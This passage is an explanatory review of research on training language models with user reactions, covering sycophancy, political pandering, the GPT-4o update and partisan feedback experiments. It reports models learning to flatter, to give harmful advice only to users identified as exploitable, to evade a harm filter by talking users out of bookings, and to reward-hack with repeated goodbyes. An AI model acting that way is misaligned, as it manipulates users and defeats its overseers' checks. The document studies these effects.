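In *Characterizing AI Manipulation Risks in Brazilian YouTube Climate Discourse*, Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2025) collected about 2.8 million comments on videos about climate change. They fine-tuned one copy of the language model Llama-3-8B on comments from the 10% that real people had liked most and, for comparison, another on comments chosen at random. They also trained models on comments that accepted climate change, comments that denied it and comments that denied it in extreme terms.

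Nobody posted the models' comments, so Dong and colleagues had to estimate how many likes they would have received. For each one, they found the real comments closest to it in meaning and averaged their likes:

$$\hat{\ell}(c) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c' \in N_K(c)} \ell(c')$$

Here *c* is the model's comment, *N* with the subscript *K* is the set of the *K* most similar real comments, and ℓ is the number of likes each one received.

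| Comments used for training | Estimated likes, from the closest real comment | Estimated likes, from the five closest |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion category, chosen at random | 2.20 | 2.58 |
| Emotion category, most liked | 7.25 | 7.44 |
| Accepting climate change | 3.23 | 3.30 |
| Denying climate change | 1.91 | 2.48 |
| Extreme denial | 2.37 | 2.83 |

Training on well-liked comments more than tripled the estimate compared with training on random ones. The estimate for extreme denial was far lower. But the gap between 7.25 and 2.37 doesn't show that likes discourage extreme views, because the two models were trained on different kinds of comments as well as different positions. The three climate positions are easier to compare with one another. Extreme denial did somewhat better than ordinary denial and worse than acceptance, so in this audience deniers would have gained a little by becoming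 more extreme and more by accepting climate change.

The estimates of likes are also crude. They are less reliable for the model trained on well-liked text, because its comments were less similar to their closest real matches than those of the model trained on random text (0.79 against 0.89, where 1 is identical). And if a hostile comment is close in meaning to a polite one, it gets the polite comment's likes.

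Dong and colleagues did not measure hostility either. They found that emotional comments were more likely to attract likes, but an emotional comment about the Amazon could be a furious attack on a politician or an expression of love for the forest. A model that learns from likes may also learn to judge comments by their length. The researchers trained BERTimbau, a Portuguese language model, to predict which of two comments had more likes, and it was right 88% of the time for random pairs. When the two comments were of similar length and it had no information about the video, it was right 49% of the time, no better than chance, so it had probably relied heavily on length.

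Researchers could test this more directly by combining parts of both studies. They could fine-tune one copy of a model on the political posts with the most retweets and another on randomly chosen posts by the same accounts, then count how often each copy's output attacks the other party.

### Agreeing with every user

In all these experiments the model wrote for a whole audience, but an assistant can agree with each user in turn. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a model trains on the equivalent of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. This early work used small models that are now well behind the best ones.

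The researchers created four kinds of conversation. Some users asked for advice about personal problems such as gambling, some wanted to book a ticket through a system that always failed, some were considering a risky action such as smoking for the first time, and the rest asked political questions. The political users came in four types (liberal, conservative, socialist and alt-right), and there were 12,800 opening questions in all. In one, a user reveals the answer they want by worrying that schools are neglecting handwriting and mental arithmetic in favour of screens, then asking whether schools should concentrate on the basics.

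In the political conversations, the model in training was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and another copy of the same model played the user. It rated each answer from 1 to 10. To get a finer score than a whole number, the researchers used the probability that the simulated user assigned to each rating:

$$R = \sum_{k=1}^{10} k\,P(k)$$

An answer equally likely to be rated 7 or 8 would score 7.5. The highest-scoring sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the lowest-scoring sixteenth as thumbs-down. A training method called Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) made answers like the thumbs-up ones more likely and answers like the thumbs-down ones less likely. The retrained model then answered new questions, and the process repeated.

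The model already tended to agree with users about politics before training. Over several rounds of training, it came to agree strongly with even the most extreme users. This sycophancy produced one-sided answers in every political direction, depending on the user's views. Williams and colleagues did not measure whether the answers became more hostile to political opponents, though agreeing enthusiastically with an extremist may often involve such hostility.

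The changes were much larger than in El and Zou's election task, and stronger selection is one likely reason. Picking the better of two statements can at most double the share of a rare behaviour. Williams and colleagues repeatedly picked the top sixteenth, which can multiply the share by up to 16 each time. If 1% of answers flattered the user and those answers always scored highest, they would make up 16% of the top sixteenth. If the next model copied that share, flattering answers could fill the entire top sixteenth in the next round. The real training was less tidy, but a rare behaviour can become common in a few rounds in this way.

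### Learning which users to flatter

In the political conversations, every simulated user could reward bad answers. Williams and colleagues considered this assumption least realistic for conversations about personal problems, since many people in therapy value hard truths, so there they made only some users willing to approve of harmful advice. Even when as few as 2% of users were willing, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and gave the others appropriate advice.

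Flattering everyone would not have worked. Suppose harmful agreement raises the rating by *G* with an exploitable user and lowers it by *L* with anyone else. If the model has a probability *p* of talking to an exploitable user, agreement pays only when:

$$pG > (1-p)L, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{L}{G+L}$$

If *G* and *L* are equal, agreeing with users raises the average rating only if *p* is above one half. With 2% of users exploitable, agreeing with everybody would therefore lower the average rating. But anything that identifies those users raises *p* for them and makes it worthwhile to agree selectively.

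In the main experiment, a profile described exploitable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned the pattern even faster from a less obvious clue, in a version where half the users were exploitable and differed from the rest only in liking red instead of blue. When the opening messages contained no difference, the model responded to clues later in the conversation, giving harmful answers in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of those with others.

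The 2% experiment did not use political questions, so it doesn't show that a few partisans can teach an assistant to flatter partisans. But political flattery could be easier to learn, because people often reveal their views in their questions.

Standard sycophancy tests may miss this kind of learning. Williams and colleagues ran two of them on their trained models, including one that checks whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests a different one. Training often hardly changed the scores. A model that had learned to agree with socialists about socialism had not necessarily learned to accept a user's factual mistakes, such as a wrong answer about geography.

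### Filters that look for harm

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the problem by mixing ordinary safety examples into the training. In the conversations about personal problems, this did little to reduce harmful behaviour, even when safety examples made up as much as three-quarters of the data. It did improve the models' scores on the standard tests, so the models looked safer than they were.

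They also asked GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but not reliably. In the booking task, it stopped the model from falsely telling users that it had booked their tickets, but the model instead learned to talk them out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the trip.

For political questions, the filter removed most of the conversations that the researchers considered problematic, but the model could still learn to give problematic answers from the borderline examples that remained. The researchers expected the filter to catch at most a quarter of political conversations, because only one of the four types of user tended to draw out clearly harmful answers. If an assistant tells a conservative that schools need more handwriting and a progressive that they need more computers, neither answer is harmful on its own, so a filter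 would have to compare answers to different users to detect the inconsistency.

Companies can also refuse some kinds of training. When El and Zou tried to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's public service, OpenAI rejected the election task as unsafe but accepted the sales and social media tasks.

### Film characters and real voters

The case for simulated audiences is that language models can predict people's responses well. El and Zou cite work by Hewitt and colleagues in which GPT-4's predictions for 70 survey experiments correlated at 0.85 with the actual results.

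They also tested their simulation on people, but only for sales. They showed 38 participants pairs of product descriptions, one from Llama before training and one from Llama after training with text feedback. People chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, very close to the 55.9% in the simulation. The agreement is encouraging but less precise than it looks, because the statistical test treated the 925 choices as independent, although they concerned only 49 products and 19 people judged each pair. If a few of the new descriptions were especially good, they could account for much of the result.

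Success in selling watches may not carry over to politics, where the same sentence can attract one voter and repel another. El and Zou did not choose their 20 characters to represent the parties, and Dorothy's views on immigration, for example, are unknown. Their simulated voters also compared statements from the same candidate, so none could vote for an opponent. In a real campaign, a statement that attacks the "radical progressive left" may please conservatives but drive progressives to vote for the other candidate.

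The simulated social media users also had to like one of two posts. A real user can like neither, write an angry reply or block the author. Disapproval could not count against a post, as in Konovalova and colleagues' model of authors who see only likes.

It's hard to know whether these audiences exaggerate or understate people's taste for attacks. A language model playing a partisan may rely on stereotypes, which was also a weakness of Larooij and Törnberg's simulated platform. But developers train models such as GPT-4o-mini to be polite and cautious, which could make their characters less fond of insults than the people they represent. El and Zou add that a simulated audience may prefer messages written in a style like its own.

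A more basic limitation of Williams and colleagues' political experiment is that the simulated users' taste for agreement came from a language model and the researchers' prompts. The experiment shows what training can do if users reward agreement, but it can't show how many real users would. The researchers argue that at least a minority of people plausibly would, and that even a small minority may be enough for training to have this effect.

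El and Zou point out that real people can also draw on outside knowledge and punish a message for making things up. A voter who remembers the news might notice an invented crime figure, whereas the simulated voters saw only the two statements. This protection would be weakest when the voter doesn't know the facts or is pleased by the accusation.

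## Assistants trained on the reactions of real users

Meta and OpenAI have each trained an assistant on the reactions of real users and described the results. Meta's assistant became more cheerful and OpenAI's more flattering. Neither company reported testing whether political answers had changed, so the evidence on politics comes mainly from experiments in which people talked to more and less agreeable assistants.

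### Meta's heart reactions

People who use Meta's chatbot can press and hold an answer to leave a heart, which they do for about one message in a thousand. Han and colleagues chose to train on hearts partly because users who gave more of them were more likely to come back. Users whose share of hearted answers on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. For thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher.

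Han and colleagues collected a million answers, each labelled with whether it had received a heart, and raised the share of hearted answers in the set to 10% because hearts are rare. They then trained a reward model to predict the chance of a heart. Users did not compare two answers to the same prompt, as people do in ordinary RLHF, so a heart might reflect the user's mood or the topic as much as the answer. Even so, the reward model scored an answer with a heart higher than one without about 85% of the time.

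The reward model was poor at telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones. It also gave lower scores to justified refusals, because users rarely reward a refusal. The researchers therefore combined it with two other reward models, for helpfulness and safety, trained on the judgements of expert annotators. They trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Helpfulness always had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, while the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. They then randomly assigned real users to the three versions and recorded at least a million prompts for each.

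| Measure | Hearts weighted 0 | Hearts weighted 0.1 | Hearts weighted 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that received a heart | 0.100% | 0.110% | 0.128% |
| Relative change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain amounts to 28 more hearts per 100,000 answers, with a margin of error from 19 to 37. The smaller gain is much less certain, at between 1 and 19 more hearts. These margins are calculated as if every prompt were independent, but one user may send many, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

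Han and colleagues describe the losses in helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but these percentages are hard to interpret because the score has no natural zero. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.25 points means that annotators would prefer the answer from the version trained without hearts about 56% of the time.

### Why the chatbot kept saying goodbye

Users often left a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have one. The reward model could not distinguish farewells that users liked from farewells that merely came when users tend to give hearts. Training on its scores taught the chatbot to end conversations itself. In one example, a user said hello and the chatbot replied that it had been nice chatting. In another, a user typed gibberish and the chatbot said goodbye turn after turn. Both versions trained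 on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

This reward hacking may have reduced other kinds of engagement. A chatbot that keeps saying goodbye can get more heart reactions while cutting conversations short, whereas a company that rewarded long conversations would probably have trained its chatbot to prolong them. As with the weights in X's ranking formula, the result depends on which reaction the company counts.

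The most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone. Heart reactions increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Warm answers didn't always agree with the user. One answer that the reward model scored highly urged a user, in street slang, to leave the "thug life" behind.

A reward for cheerfulness seems unlikely to produce attacks on political parties. But Han and colleagues reported no tests of political content, so we can't tell from their results whether polarising answers became more common. The chatbot could also have become more willing to agree with users' political opinions in a friendly tone, which none of the published measures would have detected.

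### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users complained that the chatbot was praising them excessively. When one mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it answered that the idea had potential. On Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the standing instructions it gives the model, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version.

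According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model, as well as flattering users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Fuelling anger is the closest either company's account comes to polarisation, but OpenAI did not say whether any of the anger was political.

OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a more specific account published on 2 May, it said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

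A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main reward scores a flattering answer one point below a frank one, while the thumbs reward scores it two points above. If the thumbs reward has a weight of *w* and the main reward has the rest, flattery's advantage is:

$$(1-w)(-1) + w(2) = 3w - 1$$

Flattery loses by 0.1 points when *w* is 0.3 and wins by 0.2 when *w* is 0.4, so a small change in the weights can reverse the direction of training. These numbers are invented, and neither of OpenAI's accounts gives the real ones.

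OpenAI also did not publish an experiment that removed only the thumbs reward, so its explanation remains a judgement by people with access to the training data. The two accounts also differ slightly. The first describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down as an existing part of how OpenAI trained its models, while the second calls the reward "additional". OpenAI may have been using existing data in a new way.

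### Return visits and the choice of version

OpenAI's tests before the release had generally gone well, but none of the tests it used to approve updates measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe that decision in more detail in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the *New York Times*. By April 2025, OpenAI had come to treat the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT each day or week as an important measure. It had tested several candidate updates on users. Four employees said that people preferred the answers of one, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI chose that update even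 though the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that HH's answers did too much to validate users and keep the conversation going.

Users' reactions therefore influenced the model twice, once when OpenAI trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and again when OpenAI chose among finished versions. A company that promises not to train on return visits could still select for engagement by making five versions and releasing the one that brings the most people back.

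Restoring the earlier version didn't completely solve the problem, because more than one recent update had been too sycophantic, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less validating, and some users complained that it was cold. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and a memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. An OpenAI spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company watches return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful.

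Some people liked GPT-4o enough to protest when OpenAI announced that it would retire the model on 13 February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that only 0.1% of ChatGPT users, perhaps 100,000 people, still used it each day. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) similarly found that many ChatGPT users on Reddit were irritated by the flattery, while some who were isolated or coping with trauma sought affirmation.

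Companies still use these reactions, as with the chat model in *CharacterFlywheel*. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, which still means using feedback. A 2024 Anthropic paper had already examined the risk and concluded that people's preference for sycophantic answers probably helps cause sycophancy (Fortune, 2026).

### Why private reactions may reward agreement

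Retweets often reward attacks on the other side, but the hearts and thumbs-ups that users give AI answers seem to have rewarded warmth and flattery. One likely reason is that retweets are public, and people may enjoy embarrassing an opponent in front of their followers. A thumbs-up is private, so it mainly reflects whether the answer pleased the person who asked.

Assistants also often answer questions about users' own plans, writing or quarrels, whereas political posts are usually about a party or a public figure. Praise for a business plan can please the user who shared it, but an attack on a politician would be irrelevant.

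An assistant that agrees with users can still produce hostile replies. If a user writes that the other party is full of traitors, an assistant trained to get a thumbs-up may be rated highest when it joins in. Under this explanation, though, the hostility comes from the user, and a polite user would get polite agreement.

Privacy is a plausible explanation, but Twitter and assistants differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't isolate its effect. A cleaner experiment would show people the same political answers and tell a random half of the participants that their friends could see their reactions. If privacy explains the difference, attacks should get more favourable reactions from that half.

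### People prefer approval to criticism

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how people respond to an assistant that takes their side. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI model over eight turns. Half talked to a model that endorsed their actions and half to one that disapproved.

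People whose model took their side rated its answers about 9% higher and said they were 13% more likely to return to it with similar questions. They were also more convinced that they were right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Training on these ratings would favour the model that gave people worse advice about their relationships.

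But the experiment had no neutral model. When Cheng and colleagues tried out neutral answers, people often took them as approval. The results therefore show that people prefer approval to disapproval, but not whether they prefer heavy flattery to ordinary politeness.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared more levels of agreement. It asked 200 people to discuss three policies, including a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version had no special instructions, one put accuracy first, and two were sycophantic to different degrees. In a separate test, a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer. The accuracy-first version was accurate 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the version with no special instructions and 9% for the most sycophantic one.

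People nevertheless found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. They rated the two sycophantic versions no higher than the ordinary one. With only about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a modest difference. But *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports a much larger experiment in which people found a chatbot less useful and less enjoyable when it was made more sycophantic than usual.

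These findings are consistent with each other if the appeal of agreement levels off. People dislike an assistant that tells them they are wrong, but once it is as agreeable as today's ordinary models, more agreement adds little appeal and may start to annoy them. Training on user reactions would then make a blunt assistant more agreeable but would not change a typical one much.

The GPT-4o update is evidence against that reassuring conclusion, since users in OpenAI's test preferred a version that was more sycophantic than the previous one. HH may have won for other reasons, such as better answers to science or coding questions. Or perhaps training on real reactions produces flattery that people enjoy, while a researcher's instruction to be sycophantic produces something cruder.

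### Do agreeable assistants make opinions more extreme?

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test with political topics. It reports three experiments with 3,285 people in all. Two of the researchers also studied attacks on the other side in retweets. In the first experiment, people discussed gun control with a chatbot that validated their views, one that challenged them, or ordinary GPT-4o (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*). A control group talked to a chatbot about cats and dogs.

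*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the validating chatbot made people's attitudes 2.7 percentage points more extreme and 4.0 points more certain, while the challenging chatbot made them 2.3 points less extreme. These are small changes from a single short conversation, and it is unclear how long they last. Ordinary GPT-4o had no significant effect on extremity, so the harm came from a chatbot that the researchers had told to agree.

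People also preferred the validating chatbot and thought it unbiased, while they saw the challenging one as highly biased. If a developer trained an assistant on users' ratings of fairness as well as enjoyment, the training could therefore reward it for telling everyone they were right.

The third experiment separated two parts of sycophancy. One-sided facts made people more extreme, while validation made the conversation more enjoyable. So an assistant could, in principle, earn a thumbs-up by being encouraging while still giving the facts on both sides. Whether training would produce such an assistant depends on the answers available to reward. If a model's most encouraging answers also tend to leave out inconvenient facts, rewarding encouragement will favour the omissions too.

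Conlon and Schwardmann found that even a measurably sycophantic assistant can bring people's choices closer together. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each, from a set of 30 that included investments, gifts to strangers and support for public policies. People first said which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the decision with an ordinary chatbot, some discussed it with a more sycophantic one, and others used no chatbot, before making a final choice. The researchers measured polarisation as the gap between the average choices of people who had initially leaned in opposite directions.

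The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it, but it narrowed the gap by 0.22 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect. Of the 249 experts the researchers surveyed, only 10% had predicted a reduction that large, and 82% had predicted an increase. Making the chatbot more sycophantic weakened this effect but didn't widen the gap compared with having no chatbot.

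The likely explanation is that a biased assistant can still be informative. Even with 63% more supporting than opposing arguments, nearly four in ten arguments opposed the user's leaning, and some were probably new to the user. Talking to the ordinary chatbot also made answers more accurate in objective tasks.

Political opinions may respond differently, because someone with settled views on abortion has probably heard the main arguments on both sides, while someone choosing between unfamiliar investments has much to learn from a chatbot. Still, neither Conlon and Schwardmann nor Rathje, Ye and colleagues found that an ordinary assistant pushed people further apart on average. In both studies, more sycophancy moved people towards their initial opinions, compared with less sycophancy. The danger is that training on users' reactions will produce an assistant that omits most of the opposing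 case.

### Training for warmth also increases errors

Meta's training on heart reactions made its chatbot warmer, and a separate experiment suggests that warmth can lead chatbots to agree with users. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) describes fine-tuning five models, from a small Llama model to GPT-4o, on answers from 3,667 exchanges between people and chatbots. Each answer had been rewritten in a warmer style with the same content.

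The warm models made more mistakes than the original models about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, with an error rate 7.4 percentage points higher on average. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France. It also grew when users said they were sad. Anger made no significant difference, which is mildly reassuring for political conversations.

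Fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the errors. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained two of the models on cold, concise versions of the same answers, the models' accuracy stayed about the same or improved. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, with one exception, so a developer who relied on those tests could miss the errors.

Training on hearts could therefore make a model sycophantic, even if nobody rewarded agreement itself. Users reward a warm tone, and training for warmth makes the model less willing to correct them. The same may not hold for Meta's model, because Ibrahim and colleagues had their models imitate rewritten answers, while Meta trained on predicted hearts alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. Those other rewards may have limited the errors. The questions in the study also had correct answers, and a model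 that gives in over a fact might behave differently when asked for an opinion on taxes.

### Opposite answers to opposite users

According to *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), a chatbot will probably say yes if a user asks whether films are getting longer, and also if the user asks whether they are getting shorter. The political equivalent would be an assistant that confirms the views of both conservatives and liberals without favouring either side overall.

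In *AI Pandering* (2026), Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues looked for this behaviour in ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. They had a DeepSeek model play users with five political outlooks, from the populist right to the progressive left, in three tones of voice. The simulated users discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety without stating their ideology. The researchers repeated each combination of outlook and tone 100 times.

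The assistants moved towards the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations. They recommended different news sources to different users and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. The effect was strongest for users with extreme views, and the assistants sometimes encouraged them to act on those views.

Some of this agreement isn't sycophancy, since an assistant should agree with a user who says that vaccines are broadly safe. The simulated users also had instructions to win the argument and kept pressing, so the results may exaggerate what happens when a person asks one casual question. The differences in confidence are the most worrying finding, because the evidence for a fact doesn't depend on who is asking.

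*AI Pandering* describes how finished assistants behave, so it can't show that training on user reactions is the cause. A language model may also agree because it learned from human writing, in which people often talk to others who share their views. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare a model before and after training on reactions, and measure two quantities. Let *a* with the subscript *L* be the average political position of its answers to left-wing users, from −1 (far left) to 1 (far right), and *a* with the subscript *R* the average for right-wing users. Then:

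$$\text{overall lean} = \frac{a_L + a_R}{2} \qquad\qquad \text{pandering} = \frac{a_R - a_L}{2}$$

The following invented numbers show why both are necessary.

| Model | Answers to left-wing users | Answers to right-wing users | Overall lean | Pandering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| After training, if it learns to agree with each user | −0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
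| After training, if it moves left for everyone | −0.6 | −0.4 | −0.5 | 0.1 |

The evidence so far best fits the hypothesis that training on private reactions increases pandering more than it increases overall political lean. Williams and colleagues found this pattern with simulated users. Researchers could test it with real users by fine-tuning one copy of a model on the users' reactions and another on the same answers with the reactions randomly shuffled. The second copy would show how much further training alone changes the model. People with known political views would then question both copies without being told which was which.

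The researchers should count attacks on political opponents separately. If private reactions reward attacks as retweets do, the first copy should become more hostile even to parties the user never criticised. If private reactions reward agreement instead, hostility should rise mainly in conversations with users who were already hostile.

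## What happens when one party's supporters give most of the feedback

An assistant that learns to please its users could move in one political direction for everybody if most of the people who rate it support the same party. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that trained one copy of a language model on feedback from mostly Democrats and another on feedback from mostly Republicans. The copies then answered many political questions differently, and on average the differences followed party lines. But the feedback was artificial and far more partisan than any real assistant is likely to receive.

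### Feedback built from survey answers

The feedback came from a simple rule, not from people or language models simulating them. Törnberg and colleagues started with OpinionQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. It includes each respondent's answers, so the researchers could calculate the share of Democrats and of Republicans who picked each option. From 1,078 training questions, they chose the 500 on which the parties differed most.

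For each question, the untrained model wrote eight answers, each naming one option. Fifty synthetic users, each a Democrat or a Republican, then each supplied a preference pair. They preferred an answer naming the option most popular in their party and rejected one naming the least popular. The users were 90% Democrats for one copy of the model and 90% Republicans for the other. Both copies trained on the same questions and candidate answers, using direct preference optimisation (DPO).

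In the synthetic feedback, everyone votes with their party's majority, which makes each party look much more united than it is. Suppose 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans support a proposal. In a real audience that was 90% Democratic, 58% would support it. In synthetic feedback with the same party split, 90% of the pairs would favour the supporting answer.

Real people with similar politics often disagree about AI answers. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, collected ratings of answers to gender-related prompts from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement about whether answers were toxic was 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives. Models fine-tuned on liberals' ratings still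 did 5 percentage points better on emotional awareness than those fine-tuned on conservatives' ratings, though this difference concerns tone more than political opinion.

### The copies moved towards each party's answers

Törnberg and colleagues tested the trained copies on 160 new questions, again chosen because the parties disagreed about them. The questions did not indicate who was asking. The researchers repeated the whole procedure five times for each of three models, all much smaller than today's leading ones. They also tried weaker training on two of the models, with one pass through the data instead of two and a learning rate a third as high.

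| Model | Questions the two copies answered differently, stronger training | Weaker training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.9% | 3.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 12.1% | 3.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20.6% | Not tested |

The large differences therefore depended on how hard the researchers trained the models, as well as on who supplied the feedback.

Two copies can disagree without one being more Democratic than the other. To measure direction, the researchers gave each option a political margin, the share of Democrats who chose it minus the share of Republicans who did:

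$$m(a) = s_D(a) - s_R(a)$$

They then took the margin of the Democratic-trained copy's answer, subtracted the margin of the Republican-trained copy's answer, and averaged this gap over all the questions. If the Democratic-trained copy supports the proposal in the example above and the Republican-trained copy opposes it, the gap for that question is 0.2 − (−0.2) = 0.4. If they give the same answer, the gap is zero.

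The average gap was positive in all five runs for each of the three models. If feedback had no effect on direction, each model would have a 1 in 32 chance of producing five positive results.

The gap was small, however. Figures that Törnberg and colleagues used to set up a later simulation imply that it averaged between 0.02 and 0.05 under the stronger training. If Qwen's copies had disagreed along party lines on 41% of questions, and all of these had been like the proposal above, the average would have been about 0.16. Many of Qwen's disagreements probably went against the expected direction or had little to do with party. With different instructions and a different answer format, the copies still disagreed, but the partisan direction became weaker for GPT-OSS.

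The researchers did not run an important control, which was to train pairs of copies separately on the same mixture of Democrats and Republicans. Training involves chance, so two such copies would also disagree on some questions, and nobody knows how much of the 40.9%, 12.1% or 20.6% this explains. Chance alone can't easily explain why the average difference was in the expected direction in every run. The direction is therefore better evidence than the percentages that the party mixture changed the models.

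The models picked survey options, and the researchers did not check their answers for hostility. The feedback rewarded each party's typical answers, whether or not they were extreme, and the copies moved apart towards those answers. If most Democrats wanted to raise spending "a little", the synthetic Democrats would have preferred that answer to raising it "a lot". In Konovalova and colleagues' learning model, by contrast, most contacts in the one-sided audience held an extreme opinion and so rewarded extreme posts.

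### A second test with conversational answers

People don't usually talk to an assistant in multiple-choice questions. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, also used OpinionQA, but had a language model rewrite the survey questions as things a user might say and the options as replies that each argued for one position. For each of 13 groups, including Democrats, Republicans, men, women and people with different incomes, they trained separate versions of four small models on that group's most common answers.

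On new questions where groups' most common answers differed, the versions trained with DPO favoured their own group's answer 40.6% of the time and another group's answer 28.0% of the time. Before training, both figures were 29.1%. The gap was widest for the two parties. The evidence comes from the same surveys as Törnberg and colleagues' experiment, so it doesn't test the result on independent opinions, but it suggests that the result doesn't depend on training with multiple-choice answers.

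Before training, the models already matched Democrats' answers better than Republicans'. Training with equal amounts of feedback from each party improved the match more for Democrats, so the difference roughly doubled. A developer who collected as many ratings from Republicans as from Democrats might therefore still end up with a model that matches one party's supporters better.

### Issues left out of training

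A model that adopted a party's views only on the questions users had rated would be less concerning than one that also adopted them on other subjects. To test for this, Törnberg and colleagues divided the political questions into four areas: economics and welfare; foreign policy; democracy, government and the media; and immigration, culture and identity. They trained copies of the model with one area left out at a time, then tested those copies on the missing area.

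Qwen's copies gave different answers to 39.8% of questions from the areas left out of training, or 33.7% with a different prompt format. The partisan direction was the same in every run. Depending on the format, the gap was between two-thirds and just over four-fifths as large as when training covered all four areas. So feedback about welfare and foreign policy could change Qwen's answers about immigration.

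The other models were less consistent. Mistral's answers moved reliably in a partisan direction mainly on economic policy and welfare. GPT-OSS's copies often disagreed, but which copy was more Democratic varied with the issue and the prompt. Some areas also had very few test questions. Foreign policy had eight, so changing one answer moved the result by 12.5 percentage points.

Qwen's result supports the earlier concern that a reward learned on one subject can affect answers on subjects nobody has rated. A person who likes one Democratic policy is more likely to like others, and a language model has probably learned such associations from human writing. Training it to favour one policy may therefore lead it to favour the rest. The uneven results for Mistral and GPT-OSS suggest that developers can't assume this will or won't happen.

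### More feedback and mixed feedback

The researchers used a still smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, to test different amounts of feedback and different mixes of parties. They ran each version only once, so small differences between the results may be due to chance.

Disagreement rose from 20.6% with 10 synthetic users per question to 26.9% with 20 and 32.9% with 50. The extra users held the same opinions about the same questions, so a gap can widen without anyone becoming more partisan. But they also gave the model more pairs to train on, so the result is partly further evidence that more training produces larger differences.

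In the other test, the researchers gradually replaced each copy's audience with users drawn from the whole survey population. The middle column of the table shows what the two audiences would look like if that population were evenly divided between the parties.

| Feedback from the shared population | Approximate audiences of the two copies | Questions answered differently |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% Democratic and 90% Republican | 31.9% |
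| 25% | 80% Democratic and 80% Republican | 21.3% |
| 50% | 70% Democratic and 70% Republican | 16.9% |
| 75% | 60% Democratic and 60% Republican | 10.0% |
| 100% | Evenly divided | 3.8% |

Full pooling almost removed the disagreement, and the partisan gap fell from 0.057 to 0.009. The last row is also a rough substitute for the missing control. Both copies learned from separate random samples of the same population, and they still disagreed on 3.8% of questions. If chance has a similar effect on the larger models, it explains little of their disagreement. But a single run of a smaller model with different training settings can't establish that.

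### Do Democrats and Republicans choose different models?

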